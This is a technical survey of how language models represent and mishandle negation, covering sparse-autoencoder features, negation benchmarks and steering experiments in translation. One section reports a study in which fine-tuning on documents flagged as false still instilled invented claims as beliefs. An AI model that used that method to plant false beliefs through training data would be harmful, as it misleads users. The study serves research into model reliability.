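# Negation and logical connectives in the sparse features of language models

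## Sparse features, negation and what it takes to represent "not P"

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into a long list of features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing a person could recognise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, and transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and occasionally wormholes.

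It is harder to imagine a feature for "not" than one for a bridge, because "not" acts on other content rather than naming a thing in the world. The same is true of "if", "and" and "every". A model might have one feature for "not" that combines with all its other features, a separate feature for each negated thing, or no feature that could properly be called negation. The answer matters somewhat in practice, because language models make measurable mistakes with negated sentences.

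### Vectors, layers and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Almost all current models are transformers, which process the sequence through a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the vector the model first looks up for the token and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. The stream itself does no computation, and whatever a layer writes persists unless a later layer deletes it.

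The attention heads in each layer carry information from one token's position to another's. Representing negation depends on this, because in "the soup is not hot" the words "not" and "hot" start out as separate vectors at different positions. A vector can represent "not hot" only after attention has brought information about "not" to the position of "hot", or information about both words to a later token.

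According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, a vector along which a model's activations vary as some property of the input varies. A model would seem to need as many dimensions as it has concepts, but its activation vectors have only a few thousand, which is far fewer. The superposition hypothesis proposes that directions need only be nearly perpendicular to one another, since a high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Concepts stored this way interfere with one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs this interference only if few concepts are active at a time.

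### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, one can try to recover the directions by looking for a large set of vectors of which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Given a residual-stream vector $x$, the encoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and the decoder then rebuilds the original as

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

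Each entry of the vector $f$ is the activation of one feature, which measures how strongly that feature is on. $f$ often has many times more entries than $x$. In the basic version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves most features off. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. Suppose that at the last token of "the soup is hot" a food feature has activation 4, a heat feature has activation 7, and all other features are at zero. The reconstruction is then $b_{dec} + 4d_{food} + 7d_{heat}$.

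Training pushes in two directions at once. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the autoencoder minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2,$$

where the left-hand term punishes a bad reconstruction and the right-hand term charges for every bit of activity. (The factor $\|d_i\|_2$ closes a loophole: without it the network could shrink its activations and lengthen its decoder vectors to match, and so dodge the charge.) *LangFIR* (2026) describes two common alternatives. A Top-K autoencoder keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest, and a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes any activation that falls below a learned threshold. Activations in these designs do not go below zero, so a feature can be on to some degree or off, with no setting for "the opposite of this", a limit that bears on negation in particular.

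An autoencoder's dictionary is the set of features it learns. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports similar sparsity for the openly available dictionaries of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with hundreds of features active out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

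The autoencoder learns its features without labels. A person or another language model labels a feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they seem to have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore distinguish a feature, which is a number that the network computes, from a concept, which is a description in words. One of their examples is a feature labelled "Phrases emphasizing negation or absence", from a dictionary trained on speeches in the US Congress. Cunningham and colleagues, working with much smaller models, found a feature for the apostrophe in "don't", "won't" and "wouldn't".

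Here, a negation feature is any feature that is more active on negated inputs than on matched affirmative ones. This definition requires only a correlation, so a feature that detects the letters "n't" could meet it without performing logical negation.

To test whether a direction affects the output, rather than only correlating with negation, researchers intervene on the model's activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction $d$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha d$, and see how the output changes. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, averaged the difference between the activations for negated sentences and for their affirmative counterparts. They then added or subtracted the resulting direction during translation, which inserted negations into the output or removed them.

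Ablation means switching off a component or feature to find out what depends on it. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated another of their apostrophe features, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", which follows the apostrophe in possessives and in "let's".

The logit lens converts a vector from the middle of the model into a score for every token, using the same final step that the model normally applies to the last layer's output. The scores show which tokens the vector promotes. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), expected the activations to also hold information that token scores would not reveal.

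### What "not" does

Logicians write P for any statement and ¬P for its negation. In classical logic ¬P is true exactly when P is false. There are only four ways to map one truth value to another (leave it alone, always return true, always return false, or swap the two), and only the swap expresses any kind of opposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes the operator as one that toggles truth value and can apply again to its own output. Toggling twice brings back the original value, so ¬¬P is equivalent to P. (Intuitionistic logic is stricter and allows only the step from P to ¬¬P.)

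Negation works the same way whether P is about soup or prime numbers, and even if nobody has uttered P before. The negated expression also doesn't have to be a full sentence. On the account by the linguists Edward Keenan and Leonard Faltz, "not" always picks out the complement of what it applies to, within the set of meanings that expression belongs to, which is why English can use the same word in "not hot" and "not every".

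The meaning of a negated sentence depends on the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that some people stayed, ¬∀x Left(x), or that everyone did, ∀x ¬Left(x). "She didn't marry him because he's poor" can mean that his poverty is why she didn't marry him, or that she did marry him, but not because he's poor. The words are the same on both readings, so a system that registers only which words are present cannot tell the readings apart.

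English negation does not always behave like ¬ either. In dialects that use the construction, "I can't get no satisfaction" has two negative words but expresses one negation. The two negatives in "not unhappy" do not cancel, because a person can be neither happy nor unhappy. In a distinction that goes back to Aristotle, "happy" and "unhappy" are contraries, which can both be false, rather than contradictories, exactly one of which must be true.

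### Contradictories and contraries

"Not hot" is the contradictory of "hot", meaning that exactly one of the two is true of any bowl of soup. "Cold" is a contrary of "hot", since the two cannot both be true of the same bowl but can both be false.

| The soup is | "hot" | "not hot" | "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| steaming | true | false | false |
| lukewarm | false | true | false |
| chilled | false | true | true |

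"Cold" implies "not hot", but not the reverse. "Unhappy" is related to "happy" in the same way, so someone who is not unhappy is not necessarily happy.

A statement has only one contradictory, up to rewording, but it can have several contraries that mean different things. The philosopher Peter Geach's example is "Every cat detests every dog", which has the contraries "No cat detests every dog" and "There is no dog that every cat detests". These two contraries are true under different conditions. An operator can therefore produce the contradictory of P from P alone, but it can't produce "the contrary" of P, because there may be several. Getting from "not hot" to "cold" requires knowledge of temperatures, and getting from "not red" to a particular colour requires choosing one. A model that had only memorised opposites would therefore represent many contraries without representing negation.

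People also use the negation of a word to mean its opposite, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. "I don't like him" usually conveys dislike. "Not happy" tends to suggest "rather unhappy", although "not sad" doesn't similarly suggest "happy". Where the context leaves only two options, denying one amounts to asserting the other. We should expect a model trained on human text to learn the same inferences, so when it treats "not hot" as "cold", it may be following usage correctly.

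*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) applied the logit lens to attention outputs at the end of prompts containing "not Y". When Y was "gas", the promoted tokens included "solid"; when Y was "in Asia", they included "America". Both tokens are contraries of Y, since something can be neither (a liquid is neither a solid nor a gas). The model may have replaced "not gas" with another state of matter. But a vector that represented the true contradictory might well also appear as "solid", because the logit lens can only display tokens from the vocabulary, and English has no ordinary single word for everything that isn't a gas.

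### Inactive, undecided, denied

"I don't believe that you're telling the truth" can describe someone who thinks you are lying, someone who is undecided, or someone who has never considered the matter. Philosophers who treat denial as an attitude in its own right insist on distinguishing these cases. *A Paradox of Rejection* treats denial as an opinion as strong as assertion, and both as incompatible with suspending judgement.

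Three states are similarly easy to confuse when interpreting sparse features: the feature for P is inactive, the model represents P as neither true nor false, or the model represents P as false. An inactive feature doesn't show that the model represents P as false, because nearly all features are inactive at a typical token. In the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 of a million features are active at once. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is inactive while the model processes a soup recipe, but we can't infer from this whether the model represents the bridge as demolished.

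The slide in the other direction, from activity to assertion, fails as well. When Templeton and colleagues check what a feature stands for, they ask whether the concept is reliably *present in the context* when the feature is on. Heat is present in the context of "the soup is not hot". A heat feature could be strongly active there, and a dictionary that reported only that feature would give the same reading for the sentence and its negation. (Wittgenstein remarked on something like this in human thought: it feels as if one had to make a proposition true in a certain sense in order to negate it.)

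If a model represents that P is false, some feature, combination of features, or direction outside the dictionary must be present when the text denies P and absent when the text leaves P open or never raises it. An experiment that compares only "the soup is hot" with "the soup is not hot" cannot establish this. It also needs a sentence that leaves the question open, such as "nobody has tasted the soup yet", and a sentence about something else.

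### Four tests

A feature, direction or circuit could meet some requirements of logical negation but not others, so it helps to check each requirement separately.

A candidate is general if it works for any P. Success on "hot", "happy" and "open" is weak evidence of this, because each has a familiar opposite that a model could have stored. Harder tests use predicates with no ready antonym ("has a receipt", "was born on a Tuesday") and predicates that played no part in finding the candidate. Nguyen and colleagues did the latter by testing their direction on sentences that shared no predicates with those they extracted it from. A model could also cover many cases by keeping a separate feature for each negated concept, but the number of features needed would itself be a problem.

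Even a fully general "not" has to attach to the right thing, and this is the matter of binding. Compare "the soup is hot and not salty" with "the soup is salty and not hot". Suppose that by the final token a dictionary represents each sentence with a heat feature, a salt feature and a negation feature, at the same strengths. The reconstruction in both cases is

$$b_{dec} + f_{heat}\,d_{heat} + f_{salt}\,d_{salt} + f_{not}\,d_{not},$$

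and since addition ignores order, the two sentences have become one vector. Something more has to separate them. It might be a difference in the strengths, information left behind at earlier token positions, or a feature for "not salty" as a unit. Scope poses the same problem within a single clause, as in the two readings of "everybody didn't leave".

Negation reverses the direction of inference. If B follows from A, then ¬A follows from ¬B. For example, anyone who has eaten kumquats has eaten fruit, so anyone who hasn't eaten fruit hasn't eaten kumquats. Someone who hasn't eaten kumquats may still have eaten other fruit. A candidate passes the reversal test if turning it on or off changes which conclusions the model draws, in the way this rule requires. This test is harder to meet than one that only requires a change in wording. If steering along a direction adds a "not" to a translation,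 the direction controls whether the output is negated, but it is not yet known whether it also stops the model from concluding "fruit" from "kumquats".

Iteration concerns how negation combines with more structure, including another negation. In "it is not the case that the soup is not hot", a feature that merely registers the presence of negation will be active, perhaps more strongly than for a single "not", even though the whole sentence says that the soup is hot. Test sentences need to be chosen with care, because "not unhappy" does not quite mean "happy" and "can't get no" usually means "can't get any". Negation also has to work inside clauses that nobody asserts. "If the soup is not hot, send it back" contains a negation but denies nothing, a point Frege used to distinguish negation from denial. A feature that tracks denial or disapproval would look much like a negation feature on simple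 sentences, but the two would behave differently on conditionals like this one.

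## How reliably language models handle negation

The earliest large tests of negation in language models used sentences with a missing word. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, hid one word in each of thousands of factual statements and compared a model's guesses before and after they inserted "not" or a similar negation. They produced 42,867 negated sentences. One model they tested was BERT, which Google had trained to fill in hidden words. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". In the largest group of facts, its first guess stayed the same after negation 45% of the time.

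In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) compared the probabilities BERT assigned to a true and a false ending for the same sentence. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every case after openings like "A robin is a", but in no case after negated openings like "A robin is not a", where the true and false endings trade places. A model that always picked the word more closely associated with "robin" would get the same scores.

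Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on new examples) to label sentences as true or false, and it then classified every unseen test sentence correctly. This doesn't show that BERT learned to handle negation in general, because the test sentences used only 20 adjectives, in ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad", and the model could have passed by learning those pairs.

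### From filling blanks to answering questions

By 2023 researchers could put questions to the models directly. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and asked open models whether each sentence was true. They also made false statements by swapping in unrelated words. Negation therefore sometimes turns a truth into a falsehood and sometimes does the reverse. Here is the accuracy of two of the models on each kind of sentence, with an example about birds' bills:

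| Example | Correct answer | LLaMA-65B | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds | True | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds | False | 3.1% | 96.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | False | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | True | 99.3% | 6.2% |

The other rows suggest that LLaMA-65B scored 3.1% because it answered "True" to nearly everything, whether or not the sentence contained "never". Flan-T5-XXL had the best overall accuracy, 66.1%, but it answered "False" to nearly everything except plain true statements. That answer was right for "never part of birds" and wrong for "never part of human bodies", where the negation should turn a falsehood into a truth. Its answers to sentences with "never" resemble a function that always returns false much more than one that swaps true and false. A benchmark made only of true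 facts and their negations would have missed this and given the model about 90%.

In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues ran models up to the size of GPT-3 on six existing tests. In one of these, a reversal test like the kumquat example, a model is told that a man does not own a dog and should not conclude that he does not own a mammal. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored 47% on this test, where guessing would score 50%. With a warning in the prompt that the question required reasoning about negation, it scored 40%. Truong and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to infer "mammal" from "dog" and did so regardless of the "not".

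Instruction training helped on most of the other inference tests. Among models without it, larger ones were, if anything, less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. Truong and colleagues found in a small trial that ChatGPT did well on hard examples, and warned that their conclusions might not hold for newer models.

Later results partly support this. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90% overall mostly did well on the negated inferences too, but GPT-4o models scored at or below chance on three negated patterns when the prompt contained no worked examples. Weaker models failed on different patterns from one another, so the paper attributes the errors to quirks of particular models rather than to a general failure on negation.

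### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

Any city except Madrid is a reasonable answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 105,048 examples, each pairing an ordinary prompt with a negated version. They adapted the prompts from six existing datasets. PopQA and RippleEdits test recall of facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning over supplied documents, and GQA and PTR ask about images. They used grammatical rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" next to the verb of the main clause rather than in a subordinate clause. This produced 126,756 pairs, of which a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected 17%. Most of the rejected pairs contained "never", which adds a reference to time ("What is never the capital of India?").

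Each model receives the original and the negated prompt in separate queries, and its answers yield three measures. Accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answers correctly. The answer-change rate is the share of those correctly answered questions on which the model gives a different answer under negation. The category-preservation rate is the share of those changed answers that are still the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks for a city.

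| Model | Original accuracy | Answer changed | Category preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

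Even the best model on this measure repeated its original answer 37% of the time, and the worst did so 71% of the time. When the models changed their answers, they nearly always stayed within the category, so it is unlikely that they had failed to understand the topic.

The rates behind this ranking are not strictly comparable, because each covers only the questions that the model first got right. Llama and OLMo also cannot process images, so their averages cover four datasets while the others' cover six. Still, the ranking does not follow general ability. Gemma 3-27B, an open model that Google released in 2025, ranks above both GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Within the Gemma family, the larger models did better, the opposite of what Truong and colleagues found in 2023. Results also vary widely by dataset. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on 73.7% of the GQA image questions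 but only 34.9% of the SynthWorlds questions.

On average across the six open models, a model repeated its original answer under negation more often when it had given that answer a higher probability. The strength and shape of this relationship varied between models. A person who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by contrast, should find it easy to avoid saying "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues attribute the repetitions to an internal correction that is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer.

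The same study also found that models have favourite answers to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked what is not a given country's capital will usually be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, the answer-change rate was lower when the original answer was also the most common answer under negation. This result could be partly circular, because a model makes an answer common by repeating it.

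Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on this benchmark without teaching it to work out which answer the negation excludes. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3-12B on negated PopQA questions, each with an alternative answer to imitate. The answer-change rate on new PopQA questions rose from 58% to 97%, but the model had learned to rely on a few stock replies. When its most common negated answer happened to be the original answer, the rate fell from 34% to 19%. A second method, which demanded a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer, also reached 97% on PopQA and raised the rate on the other five datasets from 47% to 85%. It kept the answers far more varied than the first method did, and it raised the rate in cases where the most common negated answer was the original one, though only to 40%.

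GPT-5.6 Luna filtered the questions and judged the answers in this study, and was also one of the models tested. Three of the researchers checked its judgements on a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers, and their majority view agreed with 98% of its verdicts on repetition. The judging is probably sound, because deciding whether two short answers are the same is easy, but the check did not cover Luna's verdicts on its own answers.

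### Is the question too odd to count?

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain. Someone who did might have mistyped, so "Madrid" could be a sensible guess at what they meant. If models answer "Madrid" for this reason, the benchmark measures how they correct strange questions and is much weaker evidence of whether they understand "not".

The benchmark cannot rule this out. Yoon and colleagues told the filtering model to judge each question's grammar and meaning but ignore whether it was unusual. Nobody tested people on the negated questions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 29–63%.

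Ettinger's older results show how much naturalness can matter. She tested BERT on a small extra set of sentences (16, by Kassner and Schütze's count), some written to sound natural with their negation and some not. The larger BERT model gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in 100% of the natural negated sentences and 0% of the less natural ones. Even on the natural ones, BERT's top predictions often included a word and its opposite, such as "difficult" and "easy", so the perfect score doesn't show that it handles negation reliably. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT predicted city names for "The capital of X is", but its top predictions for "The capital of X is not" were words like "listed" and "known". They considered these good answers, since people write sentences like that more often than "The capital of X is not Paris". Truong and colleagues also cite Gubelmann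 and Handschuh (2022), who used carefully matched sentences and concluded that earlier studies had underestimated models' sensitivity to negation.

People can, however, understand odd negated sentences when they have to. Two native speakers checked a sample of García-Ferrero and colleagues' sentences and thought nobody would say most of them; one found only 20% plausible. Yet both gave the expected true-or-false answer about 90% of the time. A true-or-false question makes the task clear, though, while "What is not the capital of Spain?" leaves the reader to guess why anyone is asking.

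Models also mishandle negation in ordinary uses such as prohibitions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. In the paper's own experiments, accuracy changed dramatically when the negation was a prefix instead of the word "not", even though the meaning stayed the same. My reading of "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typo might explain some of the repeated "Madrid" answers, but it would not explain either of these results.

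### Answering at once and reasoning first

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. This should make the Spain question much easier, because a model that has written "the capital is Madrid, so I need a different city" only has to name another city. Yoon and colleagues do not report whether they allowed this. The open models whose internals they studied probably answered immediately, since the analysis treats the last token of the prompt as the place where the prediction forms. Their description of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 does not indicate whether those models reasoned first. The 48% and 60% figures may therefore be a poor guide to how either model performs when it does.

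*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true" and asked whether some proposition held. Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on the main test set. The rules use "not" as in logic programming, where "not y" roughly means that y cannot be established. When the rules run in a circle, this leaves room for different conventions. Suppose that e is true if f is not, and f is true if e is not. There are two consistent ways to assign truth values, one with e true and one with f true, so whether e counts as true depends on the convention.

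- Under a "credulous" convention the answer is yes, because e is true in at least one consistent assignment.
- Under a "skeptical" convention it is no, because e would have to be true in all of them.
- Under the "well-founded" convention e is undefined.
- A fourth convention describes a step-by-step search for a proof, and here the search never ends.

The prompts named the convention to use, and software solvers supplied the correct answers for 120 sets of rules. Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were right every time under all four conventions. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect on three but scored 81% on the well-founded one. It usually identified the circle as undefined but then treated "undefined" as "false". Three older open models, two of them with 32 billion parameters, scored between 31% and 74%. Their answers also changed on more than half of the rule sets when Bao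 and colleagues shuffled the rules.

This is good evidence that the best models can apply "not" well beyond familiar opposites, because abstract propositions have no antonyms and the main test set chained negations eight deep. But Bao and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning, and a model that works through a problem in writing can keep track of each negation in its own text. So we can't conclude from a perfect score that the model represents "not P" in a single internal vector. We also can't tell from it why Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% here and 60% on Yoon and colleagues' questions. The explicit rules, the room to reason, or a question with a clear purpose may have helped.

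### Learning from text marked as false

In all of these tests, the negation is in the model's context when the model answers. After fine-tuning, the model has to use what it learned in later conversations where the original text is absent. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues described a failure in this setting, which they named Negation Neglect.

Researchers invented six false claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. For each claim, they generated documents that reported it as fact, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that it was false. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on these documents and asked it 50 questions about each claim. Before fine-tuning, 2.5% of its answers treated the claims as true. Afterwards, 88.6%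 did. Fine-tuning on the same documents without warnings produced a rate of 92.4%, so the warnings made little difference.

The effect persisted even when a sentence declaring the claim false came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned it. Adding what actually happened, such as the name of the sprinter who won, reduced belief in the claim more, to 39.9%.

Putting the negation inside the claim worked. Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents that presented the claims as myths, with sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". For the two claims they tested this way, belief after fine-tuning was 0% and 7%. The 7% was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. The model denied this in open conversation but still tended to fill in "dentist" when a sentence left a gap for his job, because so many documents had mentioned him and dentistry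 together.

The way fine-tuning works suggests why the position of the negation matters so much. Training adjusts the model to make each next token in the document more probable. If the document says "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold", the model learns to produce that sentence, and it learns much the same thing whether or not a neighbouring sentence calls it false. To learn the warning properly, it would have to store the claim and its denial together and retrieve both whenever someone asks about Sheeran. That is a problem of binding, spread over several sentences. When the document says "did not win", the denial is part of the sentence that the model learns to produce, so there is nothing to reattach later. (The myth documents were newly written and covered only two claims, so the position of "not" was not the only thing that changed.)

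Another experiment supports the idea that models tend to end up believing the claim. Mayne and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on both the flagged documents and conversations in which it denied the claim. The model learned to deny the claim, and it predicted the documents as well as a model trained without the conversations. When they removed the conversations and continued training on the documents alone, its belief in the claim rose quickly. So a model can represent the claim as false and still fit the documents, but further fine-tuning on them alone moves it away from that solution, for reasons that remain unexplained.

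When Mayne and colleagues instead put the same flagged documents in the prompt of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, without fine-tuning, belief was much lower, at 15.3%. The prompt then contains both the warning and the claim, so attention can carry information from one to the other. After fine-tuning, the prompt contains only the question, and the model has to rely on whatever association training left in its weights.

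Negation Neglect is therefore a poor guide to whether a model understands "not" in a sentence it is reading. Labelling the claims as fiction, or giving them a 3% chance of being true, also failed to prevent belief. In the smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to above 97% under every alternative label tested. Like the warnings, these labels sit outside the sentence they qualify. These results come from fine-tuning on many documents about a single claim, and it is not yet clear how far they apply to a model's original training, where most falsehoods compete with plenty of text that states the truth.

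## Features that respond to negation

A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" may represent the "not" internally but make too little use of it. One way to check is to look for a negation feature in the model's feature dictionary.

### Ranking features by their response to "not"

Consider "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price". The topic, the person and most of the grammar are the same, so most features should be about equally active on "happy" in both sentences. A feature that is much more active in the negated sentence is a candidate. Any single pair can mislead, so researchers average over many pairs and rank every feature $f$ by

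$$\delta_f = \mu_{neg,f} - \mu_{pos,f},$$

where $\mu_{neg,f}$ and $\mu_{pos,f}$ are its mean activations on the negated and the affirmative sentences.

Nguyen and colleagues used this ranking alongside the averaged negation direction described earlier. They had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. In each language, they used 150 pairs to find features, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test, and no predicate appeared in more than one group.

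The pairs control for grammar as well as topic. Negating "He likes soup" gives "He does not like soup", which adds "does" and changes the verb, so a feature for "does" would rank highly. The English pairs therefore use only "be", "can", "will" and "should", which need only "not" added. The pairs in the other languages also use one form of negation each: "ne ... pas" in French, "không" in Vietnamese and "不" in Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues measured activations at the first token of the predicate ("happy" in the example) because this position gave more consistent steering results in their preliminary experiments.

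A high $\delta_f$ shows only a correlation with negation, and the mean doesn't show how consistently a feature responds. A feature with activation 5 on every negated sentence has the same mean as one with activation 50 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest. The pairs also include no sentences that leave the matter open, such as "He might be happy with the price", so the ranking can't separate a feature for denial from one that is active whenever a statement isn't affirmed.

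Nguyen and colleagues therefore used the ranking only to find candidates, which they tested by steering. They used existing dictionaries for three models: Gemma-3-4B, with about 16,000 features per layer, Qwen3.5-9B, with 64,000, and Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,000. They first steered with the ten highest-ranked features of a layer together, which worked well in three layers of Gemma, five of Qwen and two of Llama. They then tested the 100 features from those layers one at a time. Only a small fraction strongly affected polarity. They kept the best feature from each model, judging by English sentences alone.

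### Adding and removing negation in translation

Each model's task was to translate a sentence. While the model read the source sentence, Nguyen and colleagues added the feature's decoder direction $d_f$ to the residual stream at every token $t$ of that sentence:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,\delta_f\,d_f.$$

They did not intervene on the instruction or the model's own output. A positive $\alpha$ should add a negation to the translation, and a negative $\alpha$ should remove one.

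To decide how hard to push, they used the averaged direction, $v$, as a yardstick. At the three layers in question, adding $4v$ worked best, so they gave the feature's push the same length. The factor $\delta_f$ then cancels, leaving

$$h'_t = h_t \pm 4\,\|v\|\,\frac{d_f}{\|d_f\|}.$$

The push is thus four times as long as the average difference that a real "not" makes. In Gemma-3-4B it may be more exaggerated still. Nguyen and colleagues found that one dimension of that model's activations accounts for 85–93% of the squared length of $v$ but has almost no effect on polarity. Without that dimension, $v$ would be roughly a third as long. (They measured this in layer 10, and the feature they chose is in layer 4, so the figure there could differ.)

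A translation counted as a successful flip only if it had the intended polarity, was in the requested language, kept the rest of the content, and was not degenerate text such as a word repeated over and over. Content was checked by comparing the translation's letter sequences with those of the model's ordinary translation of the opposite sentence. Sentences whose polarity the model got wrong without steering were excluded. The table gives the percentage of successful flips, rounded to whole numbers.

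| Feature | Negation | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4, feature 331 | added | 96% | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4, feature 331 | removed | 91% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10, feature 43677 | added | 97% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10, feature 43677 | removed | 95% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13, feature 12611 | added | 84% | 72% | 87% | 90% |
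| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13, feature 12611 | removed | 91% | 57% | 92% | 82% |

These are high rates for a single feature. Adding negation is more impressive than removing it, because a disturbance can easily make a model drop a "not" but is unlikely to make it insert one in the right place. Across five runs, random directions of the same length as the averaged one had median rates of up to 8% for removing negation and 0% for adding it.

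The Llama feature is clearly weaker, especially in Vietnamese. This might be because its dictionary came from the base model, before instruction training, but Qwen's dictionary also came from a base model.

The same three features also worked on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose them. When the models translated from these languages into English, the Gemma and Qwen features succeeded at least 86.9% of the time and the Llama feature at least 77.2%.

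Nguyen and colleagues then tested the features on 216 longer sentences from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, such as "Schneider testified via videolink from a USAF base in his homeland". The Gemma and Qwen features added and removed negation more than 90% of the time. Llama's feature removed it at least 91.6% of the time but added it in only 67.9% of French sentences and 62.9% of Chinese ones.

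The scoring was fairly reliable. Human evaluators checked outputs from Gemma-3-4B and agreed with the automatic verdict on 96.5% of the short sentences and 93.7% of the longer ones, for which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra was the judge. In 106 of the 109 disagreements on longer sentences, the judge had accepted a flip that the human rejected, so the flip rates for those sentences are probably a few points too high.

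A single feature did about as well as the averaged direction $v$ and sometimes better. On the longer Chinese sentences, for example, Qwen's feature added negation 95.3% of the time, against 84.2% for $v$. The feature's contribution to $v$ is only one term in a long sum. If we add up the decoder directions of all the features, each weighted by its $\delta_f$, we get

$$\sum_f \delta_f\,d_f = v - (\bar e_{neg} - \bar e_{pos}),$$

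where $\bar e_{neg}$ and $\bar e_{pos}$ are the average parts of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Most of the other terms seem to be unnecessary for flipping a translation. But Nguyen and colleagues stretched this one term to the full length of $4v$, so the result doesn't show that the feature does this much work at its normal strength. Nor is the removal experiment an ablation. It subtracts a large fixed vector, which can push the activations well past the point where the feature would simply be off.

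### Where the features are active

The three features have similar effects on translations but are active on different words. Nguyen and colleagues counted the tokens on which each feature was active in 150 negated and 150 affirmative sentences per language.

Gemma's feature activates mainly on the negation marker. It activated on "not" in 132 English sentences and on "cannot" in the other 18, on "không" in all 150 Vietnamese sentences, and on both parts of "ne ... pas" in all 150 French sentences. It also activated on the Chinese word "很" ("very") in 41 affirmative sentences. Chinese speakers often put "很" before an adjective in plain affirmative statements, where "不" ("not") would go in a negative one. The feature therefore seems to respond partly to the position where a negation marker would normally appear.

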